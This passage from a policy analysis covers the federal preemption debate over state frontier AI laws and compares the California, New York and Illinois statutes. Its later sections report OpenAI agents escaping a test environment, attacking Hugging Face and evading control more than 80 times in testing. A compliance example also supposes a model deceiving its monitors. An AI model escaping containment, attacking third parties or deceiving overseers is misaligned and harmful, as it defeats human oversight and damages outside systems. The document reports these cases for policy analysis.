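Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. They also note that the Supreme Court has held it unconstitutional for Congress to bar states from legislating in a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. A moratorium without such a scheme, which Thierer still listed as an option in September 2025, could violate that rule.

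Thierer's own precedents mostly weaken his argument. He told the hearing that nobody would want 50 versions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Aviation Administration. But both agencies enforce binding rules, and the FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs at all, a kind of advance permission that Thierer opposes for AI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models and writes guidance. Unless Congress gave it new powers, overriding SB 53 would replace enforceable duties with voluntary standards.

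Two of his examples fit his plan better. In 1978, Congress loosened federal control over airline prices and routes and stopped states from regulating them. In 1998, it restricted state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax. But those laws dealt with prices and taxes, and Congress left federal aviation safety rules in place.

Gonzalez and colleagues argued that, because Congress had passed almost nothing, the real choice was between state law and nearly no law, rather than between one federal law and many state laws. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, developed this point in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), a defence of New York's frontier AI bill. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation but thinks that catastrophic risks need targeted rules. He argued that rejecting a decent state law made sense only if Congress was likely to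 offer a better one. The first state law could not create a patchwork by itself, he added, and Congress could still step in if later laws conflicted.

One weakness in Salib's argument is that companies may spend years adapting to state rules that Congress then replaces. But preempting state rules first could make a federal law less likely. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress tends to act when an industry fears multiplying state rules more than a single federal one. If Congress removed the state rules in advance, companies would have less reason to accept a federal replacement.

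Richards's position was closer to Thierer's than their testimony suggests. He opposed broad preemption, but told Lieu that he would "welcome a reasonable Federal AI statute" and that it would naturally override some state law. Most of his objections were to a ban covering nearly everything people do with computers, and they are weaker against a law limited to frontier models. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, also moved towards the middle, agreeing with Lofgren that preemption without a federal solution "would not be well received".

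### Federal proposals after the hearing

President Trump first tried to act without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on Commerce Clause grounds. Thierer had suggested in September that the department and the Federal Trade Commission might investigate state AI laws that could give rise to such a case. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained law.

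The proposal closest to Thierer's plan was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to a LawAI commentary, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

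The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but leave in place laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would last three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

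| | Thierer's plan, September 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on frontier model development | Overridden, with possible exceptions | Overridden for three years |
| State rules on AI use | General laws survive; required bias audits and assessments do not | Outside the preemption clause |
| Federal transparency duties | Optional | Mandatory |
| Outside audits of frontier developers | Not proposed | Mandatory |
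| Penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million per day |

Much of the draft resembles SB 53. It uses the same revenue threshold and the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reports and whistleblower protections among its other provisions. Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, describe third-party audits as mandatory under the draft, a requirement that goes further than SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan thus proposed to override California's law with a stricter federal version.

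This answers the complaint that preemption would replace state laws with nothing, but it did not satisfy every critic. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, welcomed the audits and the single standard. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that opposition came from industry, labour and civil society groups within ten days.

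R Street does not appear to have published an assessment of the draft. The draft's division between development and use fits Thierer's 2025 testimony, but its audits and daily fines are heavier than the "light-touch" rules he had in mind.

A week after the draft appeared, Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow responded to press reports that the White House might offer technology companies some preemption if they supported a package of online safety bills. In R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), they called this a bad deal. They wanted preemption, but they saw the bills as unconstitutional limits on speech. They objected that the bills would force app stores to verify users' ages and give the government influence over what platforms show to minors. They also feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state AI rules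 in force and add federal ones on top.

R Street's analysts also opposed a national approach when they thought its rules were too strict. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman condemned it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Such a law would keep one state from governing the others, so their opposition shows that they care about how strict the rules are as well as who writes them.

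Congressional leaders showed little interest in writing safety rules that autumn. Saunders (2026) reported in *AIPolitics 29* that the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto could push the new Congress towards light-touch legislation.

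Thierer was less hopeful. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (4 November 2026), he predicted that a Democratic Congress would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and would be unlikely to pass comprehensive AI legislation. He expected states to keep adding rules, particularly on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robotics. He saw this as a growing burden on companies, but his forecast strengthens Salib's case for keeping state frontier laws, because if he is right, Congress is unlikely to pass a better replacement soon.

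## Did state frontier AI laws become the patchwork that R Street predicted?

Thierer warned in 2025 that states would impose differing rules on the same AI models. New York and Illinois have since joined California in regulating frontier developers, and both copied most of California's text. The differences add filings, shorter deadlines and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, but a company can obey all three laws at once.

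### Bills and laws

The 1,000 state AI bills that Frazier and Thierer cited in a 2025 title were proposals. Far fewer became law, and few of those concern frontier models. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counted 276 enacted state bills that touch on AI, including budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares frontier laws in three states.

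R Street's later evidence of spreading regulation also comes largely from outside frontier AI. *AI Policy Contagion* criticises limits on AI mental health care in Nevada and Illinois, and more than 50 proposals in 2025 to regulate algorithmic pricing. The complaint about a patchwork is more plausible in these fields, because many smaller businesses use such products and the states did not start from a shared text.

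R Street also keeps a list of state AI policies it considers bad, the "AI Terrible Ten". For frontier models, it chose New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as its example, not SB 53. The distinction is odd, since the amended New York law shares most of its wording with California's.

### The three laws compared

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with its own definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a mixture of the two texts, mostly California's. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency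 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The table below compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

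| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results |
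| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

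The three laws also define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents the same way and require safety frameworks to cover the same ten topics. The start-up in R Street's cost example is therefore as far from being covered by the New York and Illinois laws as by SB 53.

Lawyers have described this result in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and describes "a de facto national compliance standard". Levi and colleagues write that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork". "Harmonized" fits the definitions and the published documents, which make up most of each law, but the duties that Illinois added are closer to a patchwork.

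Policy researchers lean towards the first view. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

New York is the most likely source of future differences. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the law and can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This partly addresses R Street's complaint about laws that reach across state borders, but it exempts few developers because most companies that sell a frontier model will have users in New York.

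### One developer in three states

A company would be a large frontier developer under the California, New York and Illinois laws if it had $1 billion in revenue last year and offered one model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, nationwide. In December 2026, it would have duties only under California's law. New York's law and most of Illinois's law would apply from January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit requirements would apply a year later.

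| Duty | Work the company can reuse | Separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One public document on the ten shared topics | New York requires the description to be "in detail" |
| Report on each new model | One system card | Illinois requires risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Risks from internal use | One summary, normally every three months | A confidential submission to each state |
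| Critical safety incidents | One short report, sent within 72 hours | Separate recipients in each state, including two in Illinois |
| Whistleblowers | One anonymous channel and one staff notice for California and Illinois | None in New York |
| Registration | The same ownership and contact details | Filings and fees in New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | Existing records, as evidence for the auditor | A yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |

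The company therefore does most of the writing only once. It would make sense to draft its framework to New York's slightly more demanding wording and publish the same text everywhere.

The company would also report incidents by the strictest deadline. Suppose it learns at noon on a Monday that its model has deceived the staff monitoring it, outside any test, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. It must tell New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday. California would allow 15 days, but the company would have little reason to hold back a report it had already written.

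If it missed all three deadlines, it could be fined up to $3 million for a first violation, or 0.3% of its revenue. A repeat could cost up to $7 million, because California's maximum stays at $1 million while New York's and Illinois's rise to $3 million each. Failing to register would add $1,000 a day in each of those two states.

The audit is the largest separate task. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company and must see unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

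Illinois's audit requirement gives some support to Thierer's argument about one state's influence. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, but the companies they meant to cover will still be audited under Illinois law. If a company uses one framework nationwide, an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois will examine practices that affect users everywhere.

A filing in one of the three states doesn't satisfy the law in the others. All three laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but in California and New York this applies only to incident reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance for the whole act, but only if the federal rule also required comparable audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication by writing a strong enough standard, without overriding any state law.

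### The first year of SB 53

The first official evidence on how SB 53 has worked is due in 2027. From January of that year, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can check the documents that companies publish but not the confidential reports they send to the state.

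The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the law as a system still being built. California has yet to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and recommends stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Its writers know the law well but are not neutral. They include Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

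Compliance has already caused one public dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 with its latest model releases. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation does not prove a violation, but it shows how the law can work without a state inspector, because outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its published reports, and the Attorney General can enforce those promises.

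The evidence on cost is indirect. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, much of SB 53 turns into law what large companies already claimed to do. If those claims were accurate, their extra costs should be modest. A company that had promised more than it did would face higher costs, though much of the increase would come from doing what it had already promised.

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Senator Wiener called this a mistake.

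SB 53 has this gap because its list of critical safety incidents is narrow. An escape that causes neither injury nor catastrophic damage can count only under the clause on models that deceive their developer. New York and Illinois adopted the same definitions, and with them the largest known gap in California's law, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have helped.

### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

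The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of that law, as well as court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53's maximum fine per violation is 400 times as high. The state's use of general laws partly supports Thierer's argument that states could use them against harmful AI without special rules for frontier models.

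But the suit also shows that general laws tend to miss problems before harm occurs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI overlooked signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI later admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The state learned the larger number only after opening an investigation.

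### Too weak, or usefully narrow?

Other critics take the opposite view from R Street and argue that SB 53 relies too heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, trading away safety and liability provisions. Because the law doesn't require audits, nobody outside a company has to check whether its framework matches what it does.

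The allegations against OpenAI make this criticism more serious. According to the complaint, the company told the public that it ran dangerous tests under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. If that is true, a published framework could reassure readers without making them safer. SB 53 forbids misleading statements and breaches of a company's own framework, but the state depends largely on whistleblowers and rival experts to detect them.

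Illinois's audit requirement is a partial remedy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor might well notice that a company had ignored its own rules for containing a model under test. But the auditor would not have to decide whether those rules were good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

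The Reason Foundation also favours free markets, but it defended SB 53 for the narrowness that these critics dislike. It argued that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and gives legislators evidence for later rules, whereas detailed technical requirements would be based on hypothetical harms. It still warned that the quarterly risk summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge". Under SB 53, companies may propose another reasonable schedule for these summaries.

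Its stronger objection is to the fixed computing threshold. Reason Foundation estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025, a developer could match it with about half as many by January 2027, and the new model would fall outside the law. Three states now use the same threshold, so their legislatures would have to update it together or create the differences they have so far avoided.

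The Reason Foundation also feared that states would choose different definitions. It pointed to New York's original bill, which covered some models that cost as little as $5 million to build, and to a Michigan bill that based coverage on spending instead of computing power. New York has since adopted California's definition, which is close to what the foundation had proposed. The Michigan approach would still create a conflict over coverage if it became law.

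Critics of regulation may also worry that a narrow law is only the first step towards a broad one, and events in 2026 give them some grounds. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said that legislators should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom, who had vetoed the broader SB 1047, asked for stronger options in a September executive order.

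The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack created more of this pressure than SB 53 did. A narrow law may even have slowed the move to stricter rules, because it gave legislators something to amend. The Reason Foundation had warned, though, that legislators might reach for "heavier tools" if disclosure became a formality, and Illinois added its audit before the attack.
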